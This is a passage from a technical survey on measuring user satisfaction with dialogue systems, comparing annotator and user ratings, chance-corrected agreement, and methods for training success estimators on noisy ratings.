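- how many goals the user had, and how many they completed
- how much progress they made, and how much friction they met
- how often the system's responses made sense
- whether the user's sentiment was negative, neutral or positive

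Usually one annotator labels each dialogue, and a second rates about 20% of the dialogues as a quality check. Komma and colleagues used most of the labeled dialogues to train an estimator.

The overall rating had a correlation (ρ) of 0.859 with goal completion, −0.807 with friction, 0.766 with coherence and 0.449 with user sentiment. The correlation with sentiment is probably weaker because people giving short commands to a voice assistant express little emotion, so annotators judge mainly by whether the user got what they asked for. The same annotator also answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who has just marked every goal as completed is unlikely to give the dialogue a low overall rating. The correlations are therefore better evidence of how annotators arrive at an overall rating than of what satisfied the users.

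### Agreement "within one point"

Komma and colleagues report that pairs of DQA annotators agreed 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the week, counting scores one point apart as agreement. On a five-point scale, two raters who choose scores evenly at random would agree by this definition 52% of the time, because 5 of the 25 equally likely pairs are identical and 8 are one point apart. Correcting for chance agreement in the same way as kappa changes 79% to (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.56, and 86% to 0.71.

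Even these figures may overstate agreement, because raters rarely use all five scores equally. In the second set of bus calls, 69% of the labels were 5 and another 17% were 4. Two people who drew scores at random from that distribution would be within one point of each other 77.9% of the time. Corrected for that baseline, 79% agreement becomes 0.05 and 86% becomes 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DQA ratings may be spread more evenly, but without their distribution or a correlation between the two annotators, we can't tell whether the reported percentages reflect good agreement or little more than chance.

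The majority rating can be favorable for most turns even when annotators agree little more than they would by chance. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether users' turns in conversations with a language model sounded natural. The majority said yes for 82% of the turns, but kappa was 0.057. Individual annotators called anywhere from 12% to 100% of turns natural, so they were applying very different standards.

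Researchers still report agreement within one point. In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians and a panel of language models scored conversations with a health assistant from 1 to 5. The panel's scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, which the paper describes as at least on par with agreement among the clinicians. That comparison is useful, but both agreement rates need the same correction for chance.

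### Choosing a scheme

| | IQ | RQ | DQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators score | The dialogue up to each turn | Each response | Each response, then the whole dialogue |
| How they form the label | Median of three | Mean of three | Usually one annotator's score |
| Best suited to | Spotting calls that are going wrong | Finding faulty responses | Counting sessions that worked |
| Main weakness | Sessions that change subject | No overall score | More questions per dialogue |

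IQ suits a system that has to react during a call, because each label describes the dialogue so far. RQ is less convenient for this because a label may depend on what the user says afterwards. For an assistant that handles many kinds of request, RQ is safer, with the DQA questions added if the team also needs to know how whole sessions went.

Annotators who count the goals a multi-purpose assistant completes still have to decide where one goal ends and the next begins. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of an assistant for Amazon employees, made this a separate step. Three language models marked where each new goal started and whether each response succeeded, and the study used the majority's label. Human experts wrote the standards and settled cases where all three models differed. A goal counted as successful only if every response to it succeeded. By this measure,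 78% of all goals succeeded, but only 66% of those that took more than one turn.

The Giants conversation would fail this test because of its first answer, although Komma and colleagues count it as a good dialogue. The strict rule helps find things to fix, but it probably understates how many users left satisfied. The method also assumes that users finish one goal before starting the next. Given the kappa of 0.16 on Alexa, a team should measure annotators' agreement on goal boundaries before relying on a count of goals.

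A five-level scale is not always better than a two-level one. In paid pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found that annotators struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so they switched to asking only whether a reply was reasonable. In *ToolTurns*, a test of assistants that use software tools, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) had language models judge whether each request had succeeded, yes or no, and rate qualities such as relevance and efficiency on five levels. The two kinds of score could rank the assistants very differently. A team that wants to know about success should therefore ask about it directly rather than infer it from a quality score.

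### How many annotators to use

A standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of what extra annotators add. If the scores of two individual annotators have a correlation of r, the average of k annotators has an expected correlation with the average of another k of

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With the agreement of 0.72 from the bus calls, averaging three annotators' ratings gives a reliability of 0.89, and averaging five gives 0.93. With the 0.20 that IQ achieved on Alexa, averaging three gives 0.43, and it would take about 31 annotators to match the reliability of three on the bus calls. When agreement is that low, rewriting the instructions is much cheaper than hiring more annotators. The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent, so it does not account for a bias they all share.

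The best way to spend a fixed budget depends on the purpose. Suppose a team can pay for B ratings, gives each dialogue k of them, and wants the average quality of a system. The variance of that average is

(k · D + R) / B

where D is the variance in quality between dialogues and R is the variance between ratings of the same dialogue. This is smallest when k is 1. If D is 1, R is 0.64 and the team buys 3,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.023 with one rating for each of 3,000 dialogues, and 0.035 with three for each of 1,000. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern when ranking systems: one rating on each document gave more stable results than two ratings on half as many.

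Other studies recommend the opposite. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that giving each item as many as 100 ratings could make comparisons between models more reproducible at the same total cost. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflict by simulating comparisons between a model that matched human raters and a slightly worse one. The cheapest reliable test of accuracy used 40 ratings per item for chatbot conversations rated for safety, but only one for social media comments rated for toxicity. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinions on an item generally needed many ratings per item.

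Most teams use three to five annotators per item, according to Pandita and colleagues. For training an estimator, collecting one rating on most dialogues and two or more on a sample, as in DQA, is a reasonable use of money. The dialogues used to test the estimator should have at least three ratings each, because an error in one of those labels can make a correct prediction look wrong.

The number of annotators also matters. If the same three people rate everything and happen to be strict, adding more dialogues will not correct their strictness. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for the same people rating whole batches of toxicity comments, the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Teams should spread dialogues over more annotators where possible and record who rated what.

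### What "expert" means

The experts in these schemes are mostly experts in rating. The IQ raters were students and, as far as the study shows, knew no more about Pittsburgh's buses than the callers did. They differed from users in that they had rules to follow and had heard many calls.

Practice with the rules helps annotators agree. In *ConDABench* (2025), three data-analysis specialists rated conversations with a data-analysis assistant from 1 to 5. The correlation between their scores rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.79 in the second, after they had discussed the cases where they differed. The samples were small, and discussion can also lead annotators to adopt the same mistake, but discussing disagreements takes little effort and shows where the instructions are unclear.

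Raters who know the subject can still disagree often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 60,896 judgments by physicians of whether an assistant's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though they could only answer yes or no. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people saying yes at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so agreement corrected for chance is only about 0.36.

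Differences in how strict the physicians were contributed little to their disagreement. Which physician made a judgment explained 2.4% of the variation, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. For an assistant that books or controls things, this suggests giving annotators whatever the transcript leaves out, such as the system's search results and whether the booking went through.

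Some disagreement will remain, and it isn't necessarily a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, including two senior communications professors, each made 1,050 ratings. The study used the median of their ratings as a reference but concluded that it should not count as ground truth, because the experts had reasonable grounds to disagree.

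Annotators need subject knowledge when their ratings have to cover correctness. Without it, they can tell that a user had to repeat a request, but they are no better able than the Copilot users in the first section to notice a wrong answer that is stated confidently.

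## Measuring how far expert ratings agree with users' ratings

Annotators can agree closely with one another and still misjudge how satisfied the user was. To find out whether their ratings can replace users' ratings, a team needs conversations that both groups have rated.

Both groups should answer the same question on the same scale, and the experts should not see the users' answers. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used this kind of design. People rated dialogues they had just held, then three outsiders answered the same questions about each dialogue and were told to judge as if they were the users. If a team instead asks users whether they would come back and experts whether the task succeeded, a low correlation may only reflect the difference between the questions.

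At least two experts should rate each conversation, because a low correlation with users could mean that the experts are inconsistent. The sample also has to be fairly large. An observed correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.61 with 100 conversations, and about 0.39 to 0.54 with 400.

### Callers and annotators on the bus line

*On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) compares the two kinds of rating turn by turn. In a laboratory study, 38 people made 128 calls to the Let's Go bus line and rated each of the 2,897 turns from 1 to 5 during the call. Experts later gave the same turns Interaction Quality (IQ) scores. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.5 and a Spearman correlation of 0.66, but their distributions differed significantly.

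As with agreement among annotators, some of this agreement comes from the scales, because every call starts at 5 on both scales and scores tend to fall as problems accumulate. The 2,897 turns also come from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than the sample size suggests.

Ultes and colleagues then asked whether an estimator trained on expert ratings could predict users' ratings. They trained five kinds of classifier on features from the call logs, such as speech recognition confidence and the number of times the system had to repeat a question. The best was rule induction, which learns a list of if-then rules:

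| Trained on | Tested on | Unweighted average recall | Weighted kappa | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | User ratings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Expert ratings | User ratings | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Expert ratings | Expert ratings | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

When the estimator was trained on expert labels instead of user labels, its recall on user ratings fell by about a third, but its rank correlation with them barely changed. For the other four classifiers, training on expert labels gave slightly higher rank correlations with users' ratings than training on those ratings. Expert labels were therefore good enough to put turns in roughly the order users would, but not to predict the exact score a user would give. This limitation may not matter to a builder looking for the worst turns, but it should concern one who wants to report an average satisfaction score.

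Ultes and colleagues also tried to translate expert scores into user scores. Their second method keeps a probability for each of the five possible user ratings and updates it after every turn:

b′(u′) = α · [Σᵢ P(o | i) · P(i | u′)] · [Σᵤ P(u′ | u) · b(u)]

- b(u) is the probability that the user's rating was u at the previous turn, and b′(u′) the probability that it is u′ now.
- P(o | i) is how well the log data o for this turn fit an expert score of i, which comes from a classifier trained on expert labels.
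- P(i | u′) is how often experts give a score of i when users give u′.
- P(u′ | u) is how often users move from u to u′ between turns.
- α scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The method picks the most probable rating. Its rank correlation with users' ratings reached 0.63, but its recall was at most 0.35. The 0.50 recall in the table is not directly comparable, because that experiment split the data by turn, so the classifier could train on other turns from the calls it was tested on. The translation also needs calls rated by both users and experts to estimate P(i | u′), so it reduces but does not remove the need for user ratings.

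### The case for replacing users' ratings

Ultes and colleagues concluded that builders should generally use expert ratings instead of user ratings. They argued that the two are similar enough, that estimators predict expert ratings more accurately, and that expert ratings are cheaper to collect.

The fact that expert labels can be predicted more accurately is weak evidence that they measure satisfaction better. Annotators and estimators use much the same record. An annotator who follows the IQ rules lowers the score when the system misrecognizes the caller or repeats itself, and the log features count these same events. The rules also limit how fast a score can change. Both the shared record and this limit make expert labels easier to predict without bringing them any closer to what callers felt. A program could predict the number of repeated questions in a call perfectly from the log, but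 that would not make the number a better measure of satisfaction.

Later models by the same group, with a larger set of features, reached a rank correlation of 0.89 with experts' ratings of laboratory calls and 0.74 with users' ratings. Expert ratings were still easier to predict, but the models' correlation with users' ratings was higher than the 0.66 between experts' and users' ratings. Users' ratings therefore seem to contain a predictable part that expert ratings don't capture. The comparison may overstate the model's performance, because the model could learn the habits of these particular callers if it trained on other turns by them. Adding hand-made labels for callers' negative emotions barely improved the predictions, so whatever the experts missed was probably not audible anger.

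The practical argument for using expert ratings is stronger. Having to press a button or speak a score after every turn makes a call longer and more expensive, and the interruptions change the conversation being rated. Most callers just want a bus time, and some may not call again if they are asked for ratings throughout. Special equipment makes rating easier but works only in a laboratory. Experts can rate recordings at any time with simple software, and they are easy to find because they need only a basic understanding of dialogue systems.

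Ultes and colleagues add that many uses, such as adjusting the system's behavior during a call, do not require the user's own opinion. But these points mostly concern ratings of every turn. Asking one question at the end of a call is much less intrusive, and a team can ask it of a random sample of callers. The study supports having experts rate turns more than it supports no longer asking users for ratings at all.

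### Experts and users on open-ended chats

*Automatically Predicting User Ratings for Conversational Systems* (Cervone, Gambi and colleagues, 2018) reports less agreement between experts and users. Members of the public talked with Roving Mind, a chatbot that competed in the 2017 Alexa Prize, and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Two members of the team that built the chatbot then rated a random sample of 100 conversations.

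| | Pearson r | Spearman ρ | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.66 |
| Expert 1 and users | 0.538 | 0.526 | 0.97 |
| Expert 2 and users | 0.401 | 0.370 | 1.02 |

Users gave the extreme scores, 1 and 5, to 39% of the conversations, while experts gave them to 21%. The averages were close, at about 2.5 for users and 2.6 for experts, so either group's ratings would have been enough to estimate this chatbot's average score. On individual conversations, however, the experts' scores typically differed from the users' by about a point.

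### Correcting for unreliable experts

The experts did not agree perfectly with each other, and this lowers their correlation with users. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without the experts' random error:

Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the expert ratings)

The reliability of a rating is the correlation it would have with a second, equally good rating of the same conversation, so we can estimate it from the correlation between the two experts, which is 0.705. The experts' average correlation with users is (0.538 + 0.401) / 2 = 0.47. Dividing this by the square root of the reliability gives 0.47 / √0.705 ≈ 0.56.

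A user's rating would correlate at roughly 0.56 with the average rating of an unlimited number of similar experts. Averaging the two existing experts would give about 0.51, so hiring a large panel would add little. Even the unlimited panel would account for only 0.56² = 31% of the variation in users' ratings.

The formula assumes that the two experts are equally reliable and are trying to measure the same thing. Their correlations with users differ, which casts some doubt on this assumption, although with 100 conversations the difference could be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Both experts had helped build the chatbot and may have shared some biases, such as giving credit for things that were hard to build. Shared biases make experts agree more with each other without bringing them closer to users, and the correction cannot remove this effect.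 The correlation for experts who had not worked on the chatbot might therefore have been higher or lower than 0.56.

This calculation does not correct for random error in users' ratings. That would require users to rate the same conversation twice, and nobody collected such ratings. If two ratings by the same user had a correlation of 0.7, the corrected figure would rise to 0.56 / √0.7 = 0.67. Random error could explain the entire gap between 0.56 and 1 only if that correlation were about 0.31, in which case users could barely reproduce their own scores. This seems too low, so at least part of the gap probably reflects things that matter to users and that experts cannot see or do not count.

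Expert and user ratings are likely to differ in open-ended chat, because there is no task outcome to check, such as a booking, and a transcript doesn't show whether the user found the topic interesting. Papangelis and colleagues found that users' personalities also affect their ratings. Experts may agree more closely with users on task-oriented dialogues, where they can often see whether the user got what they asked for.

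Unreliable expert ratings explain little of the gap between experts and users on the bus calls. If the laboratory labels were medians of three annotators' ratings, and those annotators agreed as well as the ones who rated public calls (0.72), the labels' reliability would be about 0.89. Correcting for this unreliability would raise the correlation with users' ratings only from 0.66 to about 0.70.

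### Participants and observers weigh things differently

*Predicting Ratings of Real Dialogue Participants from Artificial Data* (Georgila, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest evidence of why experts' and users' ratings differ, because the study controlled what went wrong. Eighteen people used a voice-style assistant to operate household devices such as lamps and televisions. A hidden human operator played the assistant, in either a chatty or a formal style, and in some dialogues misunderstood requests on purpose, for example by scheduling a light for 5 minutes' time when the user had said 15.

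The participants rated seven qualities of each dialogue from 1 to 7. Then 101 crowd workers with no special training each read ten dialogues and answered the same questions. On the 186 dialogues with both sets of ratings, the correlation between the two sets was 0.43 for overall quality, 0.39 for intelligence, 0.25 for enjoyment and 0.20 for naturalness.

Georgila and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each group's ratings. For overall quality:

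- Participants: 5.8 + 0.4 · chatty + 0.3 · explicit − 2.0 · misunderstanding
- Observers: 4.8 + 0.5 · chatty + 0.2 · explicit − 0.9 · misunderstanding

Each term is 1 if the dialogue had that feature and 0 if not, and "explicit" means the assistant stated what it had done. A misunderstanding lowered ratings by 2.0 points among participants, who had to correct it, and by 0.9 among observers, who only read about it. Observers may have used less of the scale, but this wouldn't explain why a chatty style affected their ratings more than half as much as a misunderstanding did, but only a fifth as much for participants.

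Differences like this can change which assistant rates higher. Suppose a chatty assistant misunderstands users in 40% of dialogues and a formal one does so in 10%. With these weights, observers would prefer the chatty assistant by 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.23 points, while users would prefer the formal one by 2.0 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.20 points.

A small set of user ratings can correct observers who are consistently too harsh or too generous, but correcting their priorities takes more data and a record of what happened in each dialogue. On 48 held-out dialogues, the observers' equation predicted participants' naturalness ratings with a root mean square error of 1.86 points, compared with 1.09 for the participants' own equation. Observers also rated naturalness lower overall. If each feature was present in half of the dialogues, their equation gives scores about 1.45 points lower on average than the participants'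 equation. Removing a constant error of that size would leave an error of √(1.86² − 1.45²) ≈ 1.2, close to the participants' equation's 1.09.

For overall quality, the errors were 1.64 with the observers' equation and 1.43 with the participants' equation. With so few dialogues, this difference could be due to chance.

### What drives an outsider's overall rating

Two studies of movie recommendation help explain what outside raters look for. Both used written conversations in which one person played the recommender. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had five crowd workers rate each of 40 dialogues. The overall rating correlated most closely with whether the recommender interested the user in an unfamiliar film and whether the user accepted a suggestion (ρ = 0.79 for both). Efficiency, defined as a suitable suggestion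 within the first three exchanges, correlated less closely (ρ = 0.59).

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, extended this to 200 dialogues and found weaker correlations of 0.62 for interest, 0.60 for task completion and 0.37 for efficiency. Ratings of single responses correlated at 0.54 with the overall rating, and the last of the three responses that workers rated in each dialogue counted most. Workers often forgave a slow start if the user eventually got a good suggestion. Of the dialogues they judged inefficient, 61.5% still counted as satisfactory.

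The workers did not take part in the conversations, so these results describe what outsiders think makes a user satisfied. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that real users' satisfaction may differ. Observers in the household study treated misunderstandings lightly, so the workers' tolerance for extra turns needs checking with users, who experience the delay themselves.

The correlations also overstate how separate the qualities are. In the larger study, workers were told to base the overall rating on the scores they had just given for the individual qualities. Even without such an instruction, raters tend to form one general impression and let it influence every answer, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found a strong halo effect when crowd workers rated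 200 conversations from the same collection on 18 qualities. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again were nearly interchangeable.

Müller and colleagues also measured the reliability of such ratings, adjusting for some workers being stricter than others. The reliability of a satisfaction rating was 0.30 for one worker and 0.69 for the average of about five. By the correction formula, the expected correlation between a single worker's ratings and users' ratings is at most √0.30 = 0.55, even if workers as a group judged satisfaction perfectly and users made no errors. With five workers, the limit is 0.83. A team that compares users with one untrained rater may therefore conclude that outsiders judge satisfaction poorly, when the disagreement is mostly due to noise in that one person's ratings.

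### Comparing the results

The direct comparisons differ in too many ways to give one answer, but they show where outside ratings come closest:

| Study | Conversations | Outside raters | Unit | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Alexa, set goals | Three annotators using RQ | Turn | 0.76 |
| Ultes and colleagues | Bus line, laboratory | Annotators using IQ | Turn | 0.66 |
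| Cervone and colleagues | Alexa Prize, open-ended chat | Two members of the chatbot's team | Dialogue | 0.54 and 0.40 |
| Georgila and colleagues | Household devices, set tasks | Crowd workers | Dialogue | 0.43 |

Both turn-level studies found closer agreement, probably partly because a user who rates many turns gives both high and low scores, and outsiders can see much of what caused them. In the Alexa Prize data, almost every user rated only one conversation, so differences in generosity between users weakened the correlation. The turn-level annotators also had detailed rules, and the users in those studies had fixed goals. The table therefore does not show that experts generally judge turns better than dialogues. It also does not show that experts who agree with users on turns can be trusted to rate whole sessions.

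### Assistants built on large language models

Recent studies address parts of this question, often with language models playing the users. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a model played various users, asked an agent to do things on a computer, and rated the results from 1 to 5. Two human annotators rated 990 results on the same scale, using the dialogue, the agent's answer and, where there was one, the user's profile. Each annotator gave the same score as the simulated user about 37% of the time, with weighted kappas of 0.37 and 0.44. Simulated ratings don't measure anyone's actual satisfaction, so these results are weak evidence of how well the annotators would have judged real people. They do show that a written profile was not enough for the annotators to reproduce the scores of the model playing that person.

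Evidence from real users suggests that outside judges disagree with users in large part because they lack information about each user's personal standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* compared 6,474 turn ratings by 90 users of a Chinese-language planning assistant with scores from outside judges, which were a small language model given various instructions. Scores from judges given no information about the user had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the user's ratings. Reusing the user's rating of a similar earlier turn gave a correlation of 0.33, and a judge that combined the response with a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36. Trained people or a stronger model might do better from the conversation alone, but they would also lack information about how a particular user tends to score.

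Even when users and experts agree, the assistant may not have done its job, because both can approve of the same failure. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three annotators rate 150 customer service conversations between language-model agents and simulated customers. The annotators agreed well with one another (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa), but the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). One deliberately weakened agent broke off in the middle of the task and still got 4.6 out of 7, the highest rating of any weakened version. Where the team can check a database or a booking record, it should compare user and expert ratings with that record as well as with each other.

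## Training on user ratings despite the noise

Expert ratings miss part of what users care about, so builders who want to predict satisfaction still have reason to train on users' own ratings. How much the errors in those ratings matter depends on their kind. Suppose a fraction e of users press the wrong button at random. If a certain kind of dialogue succeeds with probability p, the share of such dialogues that users label a success is

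p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, dialogues that succeed 90% of the time are labeled successful 74% of the time, and those that succeed 50% of the time are labeled successful 50% of the time. An estimator trained on enough of these labels understates the difference but still ranks the dialogues correctly. Errors that depend on the dialogue are more harmful. If users approve of most failures that end with a friendly goodbye but few other failures, the estimator will score friendly goodbyes too highly, however many ratings it is trained on.

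### Keeping ratings that an objective check confirms

The Cambridge group's restaurant system learned directly from verdicts of success or failure. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and comes to prefer those that bring a high reward. The reward for a dialogue of N turns was 20 − N if the verdict was success and −N if it was failure, so one wrong verdict changed the reward by the same amount as 20 turns.

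To limit such errors, the group removed dialogues where the paid tester's verdict and the objective check disagreed. This works well if the two labels' errors are independent. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, both are right on 64% of dialogues and both are wrong on 4%. The filter then keeps 68% of dialogues, with an error rate of 0.04 / 0.68, or about 6%.

The labels often disagree for a reason, as in the Cote example, where the tester never asked for the address. The filter discards such dialogues and leaves mostly clear successes and clear failures, so an estimator trained on the rest learns little about contested cases.

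The filter also requires collecting extra dialogues. Su and colleagues needed 850 dialogues to get 500 in 2015, and about 700 in 2016. Toward the end of training in the 2016 experiment, testers reported success in 85.0% of dialogues with the system trained using the filter (standard error 2.1) and 90.7% with the system trained on every tester's verdict (standard error 1.7). The comparison favors the second system because testers' verdicts were also the measure of success, but the result gives no sign that the filter was worth the extra dialogues.

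Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management*, used the filter again to improve a neural network first trained on recorded dialogues. Reported success rose from 94.5% to 98.2% after the network trained on 200 filtered dialogues. The increase is only about one and a half standard errors, and there was no unfiltered version for comparison. The filter also works only with set goals.

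### Learning to recognize success from simulated users

In 2015, Su and colleagues replaced the tester's verdict with the output of a model trained on simulated dialogues. A simulated user is a program that picks a goal, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city, and always requests everything in it, so the objective check shows whether the system supplied what the user asked for. The trained model should then be able to determine this for real users without being given their goals, and should count the Cote conversation, for example, as a success.

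The model receives 617 numbers for each turn, which encode the type of user utterance, the system's estimate of what the user wants, the system's action and the turn number. A recurrent neural network processes the turns in order, updating a running summary after each one. After the last turn, it outputs a probability that the dialogue succeeded. If the probability is above 0.5, the dialogue receives the 20 points.

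The researchers trained versions of the model on 18,000 and on 1,000 simulated dialogues, about half of them successful. With 18,000, every version labeled more than 93% of new simulated dialogues correctly. The recurrent network also coped reasonably well with 1,000. They then had paid testers train three copies of the restaurant system with the model's verdicts and three with the agreement filter. Each copy learned from 500 dialogues, and testers rated 100 more with each copy:

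| Source of the verdict | Reported success | Quality, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | 84.9% ± 2.2 | 3.77 ± 0.09 |
| Model trained on simulated users | 89.5% ± 1.7 | 3.94 ± 0.07 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The 4.6-point gap in success is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The model probably did at least as well as the filter, and it used every dialogue.

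Its main weakness is the simulator, which takes a lot of work to build and only roughly resembles real users. The input is also specific to one restaurant system. It includes that system's own estimate of what the user wants, so if the system misrecognizes a request with high confidence, the dialogue could look like a success unless the user objects. And the model predicts only whether the user got the requested information, which is narrower than satisfaction.

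### Asking only when the estimator is unsure

In 2016, Su and colleagues trained their estimator on ratings from human testers instead of simulated users, at the same time as they trained the restaurant system. They asked for a rating only when the estimator's prediction was uncertain, and allowed for mistakes in the ratings.

First, a neural network compressed each dialogue into 64 numbers. It had learned to do this from 8,565 earlier dialogues by trying to reconstruct each one from its compressed form, which requires no ratings. A *Gaussian process* then predicted success. This is a statistical method that bases each prediction mainly on the most similar rated examples and also calculates how uncertain the prediction is. It measures the similarity of two dialogues, d and d′, as

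k(d, d′) = a² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

- ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the two compressed dialogues.
- l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and a² sets how widely the predictions can vary.
- σₙ² is the noise term, which applies only when the formula compares a rating with itself. It represents variation that belongs to the individual rating and says nothing about similar dialogues.

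The method estimates all three settings from the ratings. When the noise term is large, one "failure" rating among twenty similar successes barely changes the prediction. Without a noise term, the estimator would treat that rating as fully reliable and fit its predictions to it.

The probability of success is

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where μ is the predicted score, σ² is its uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The system asked the tester whenever this probability lay between 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose μ is 1.5. If σ² is 0.5, the probability is 0.89 and the system doesn't ask. If σ² is 3, because it has seen few similar dialogues, the probability is 0.77 and it asks. The system asked every time at first and narrowed the range over the first 50 dialogues.

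Across three training runs, the system asked about 454 of 2,550 dialogues, or 18%. Up to the 500th dialogue, its reported success was about the same as that of a system that asked every time. Between the 500th and 850th dialogues, its reported success was 90.9% (standard error 0.9), compared with 87.1% (standard error 1.0) for the system that always asked. The researchers attribute this advantage to the noise term.

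The estimator was much worse at recognizing failures than successes. On the 2,096 dialogues for which it did not request a rating, it agreed with the tester 95% of the time, but labeling every dialogue a success would have achieved 90%. It identified only 52% of the 204 dialogues that testers called failures, for an unweighted average recall of 0.76. Its confidence was high on the roughly 98 failures it missed, so it did not request ratings for them and could not learn from them. A team that wants to find bad dialogues should therefore also request ratings for a small random sample, including dialogues on which the estimator's confidence is high.

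The noise term accounts for inconsistent ratings, but not for mistakes that testers make consistently. If testers usually approve of unfinished tasks, the estimator learns to count unfinished tasks as successes.

### Comparing dialogues and removing suspect ratings

Liang and colleagues trained an estimator to judge which of two dialogues is better. They had experts compare 403 pairs of Gunrock conversations and choose the one in each pair that would make a user more likely to return. The experts disagreed with the order of the users' scores on about a third of pairs. They disagreed on 45% of pairs when the scores were one point apart and 16% when they were four points apart, so a one-point difference between two users' scores is a poor predictor of which conversation experts would prefer.

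The estimator gives each dialogue a score, o, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(dialogue i is better than j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(oᵢ − oⱼ)))

Training has three stages:

1. **Learn what a coherent conversation looks like.** The researchers replaced one utterance in each dialogue with a random one and trained BERT, a language model, to tell the original from the altered version.
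2. **Smooth the ratings.** They replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar dialogues, then trained on pairs. If similar dialogues are equally good, this cuts the random error to about 0.2 points at most.
3. **Remove ratings that make predictions worse.** They calculated each rating's *Shapley value*, the average change in performance on 200 of the expert-compared pairs when that rating joins every possible subset of the others. Retraining BERT for every subset would be impossible, so they used a simpler nearest-neighbor predictor that has an exact shortcut. They removed ratings with harmful values and trained again on the rest.

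One suspect rating was a 5 for a conversation in which the system repeatedly failed to recognize the Harry Potter films and the user finally said "stop i gotta go". On the 203 expert-compared pairs kept for testing, the results were:

| Training method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's raw score | 64.0% |
| Compare pairs using raw scores | 73.0% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 83.7% |
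| All three stages | 89.2% |

Most of the improvement came before the third stage, the only one that uses expert labels. That stage shifts what the estimator learns toward experts' preferences by removing ratings that conflict with them, and the test then measures agreement with the same experts. The filtering cannot distinguish a user who enjoyed a conversation that experts found dull from one who pressed the wrong key. The 89.2% result is therefore good evidence that the estimator can find conversations experts would call bad, but weak evidence that it can predict users' satisfaction. The test was also easier than ordinary use because the researchers dropped pairs that the experts could not decide between.

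Some users tend to give higher scores than others. Comparing two dialogues cancels out this difference only if the same user rated both, and the dialogues in a pair usually come from different users. A team with several ratings per user would do better to compare dialogues from the same user where possible.

### Using real answers first and predictions otherwise

Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, had Alexa ask "Did I answer your question?" after 0.01% of eligible requests. They then judged each response with the first source available:

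1. the user's own yes or no
2. a model trained on users' answers, if it covers that kind of request and is confident
3. a model trained on annotators' labels, which cover every kind of request

The data included 1.3 million user answers for 43 kinds of request and 500,000 annotator labels. The annotator model alone found 47% of dissatisfying responses with a precision of 0.77. The full sequence found 60% with a precision of 0.81, which raised the F-score from 0.58 to 0.69. The improvement came from the model that learned from the user answers. Using real answers directly made almost no difference because they were so rare.

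The test probably favors the full sequence. Its correct labels were users' answers for requests where Alexa could ask the user and annotators' labels for the rest, so the model trained on users' answers was tested partly on the same kind of label.

Alexa also never asked users who interrupted it or told it to stop, because the question would have felt unnatural, although those users were often dissatisfied. When users did answer yes or no, they agreed with annotators on 97.4% of 4,729 responses, with a kappa of 0.79. These figures imply a chance agreement of 88%, with only about 7% of the labels negative, so the close match comes from an unusually satisfied group. Annotators can help by labeling the responses users weren't asked about, so their labels are worth collecting even when user answers are plentiful.

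### Reactions and follow-up messages

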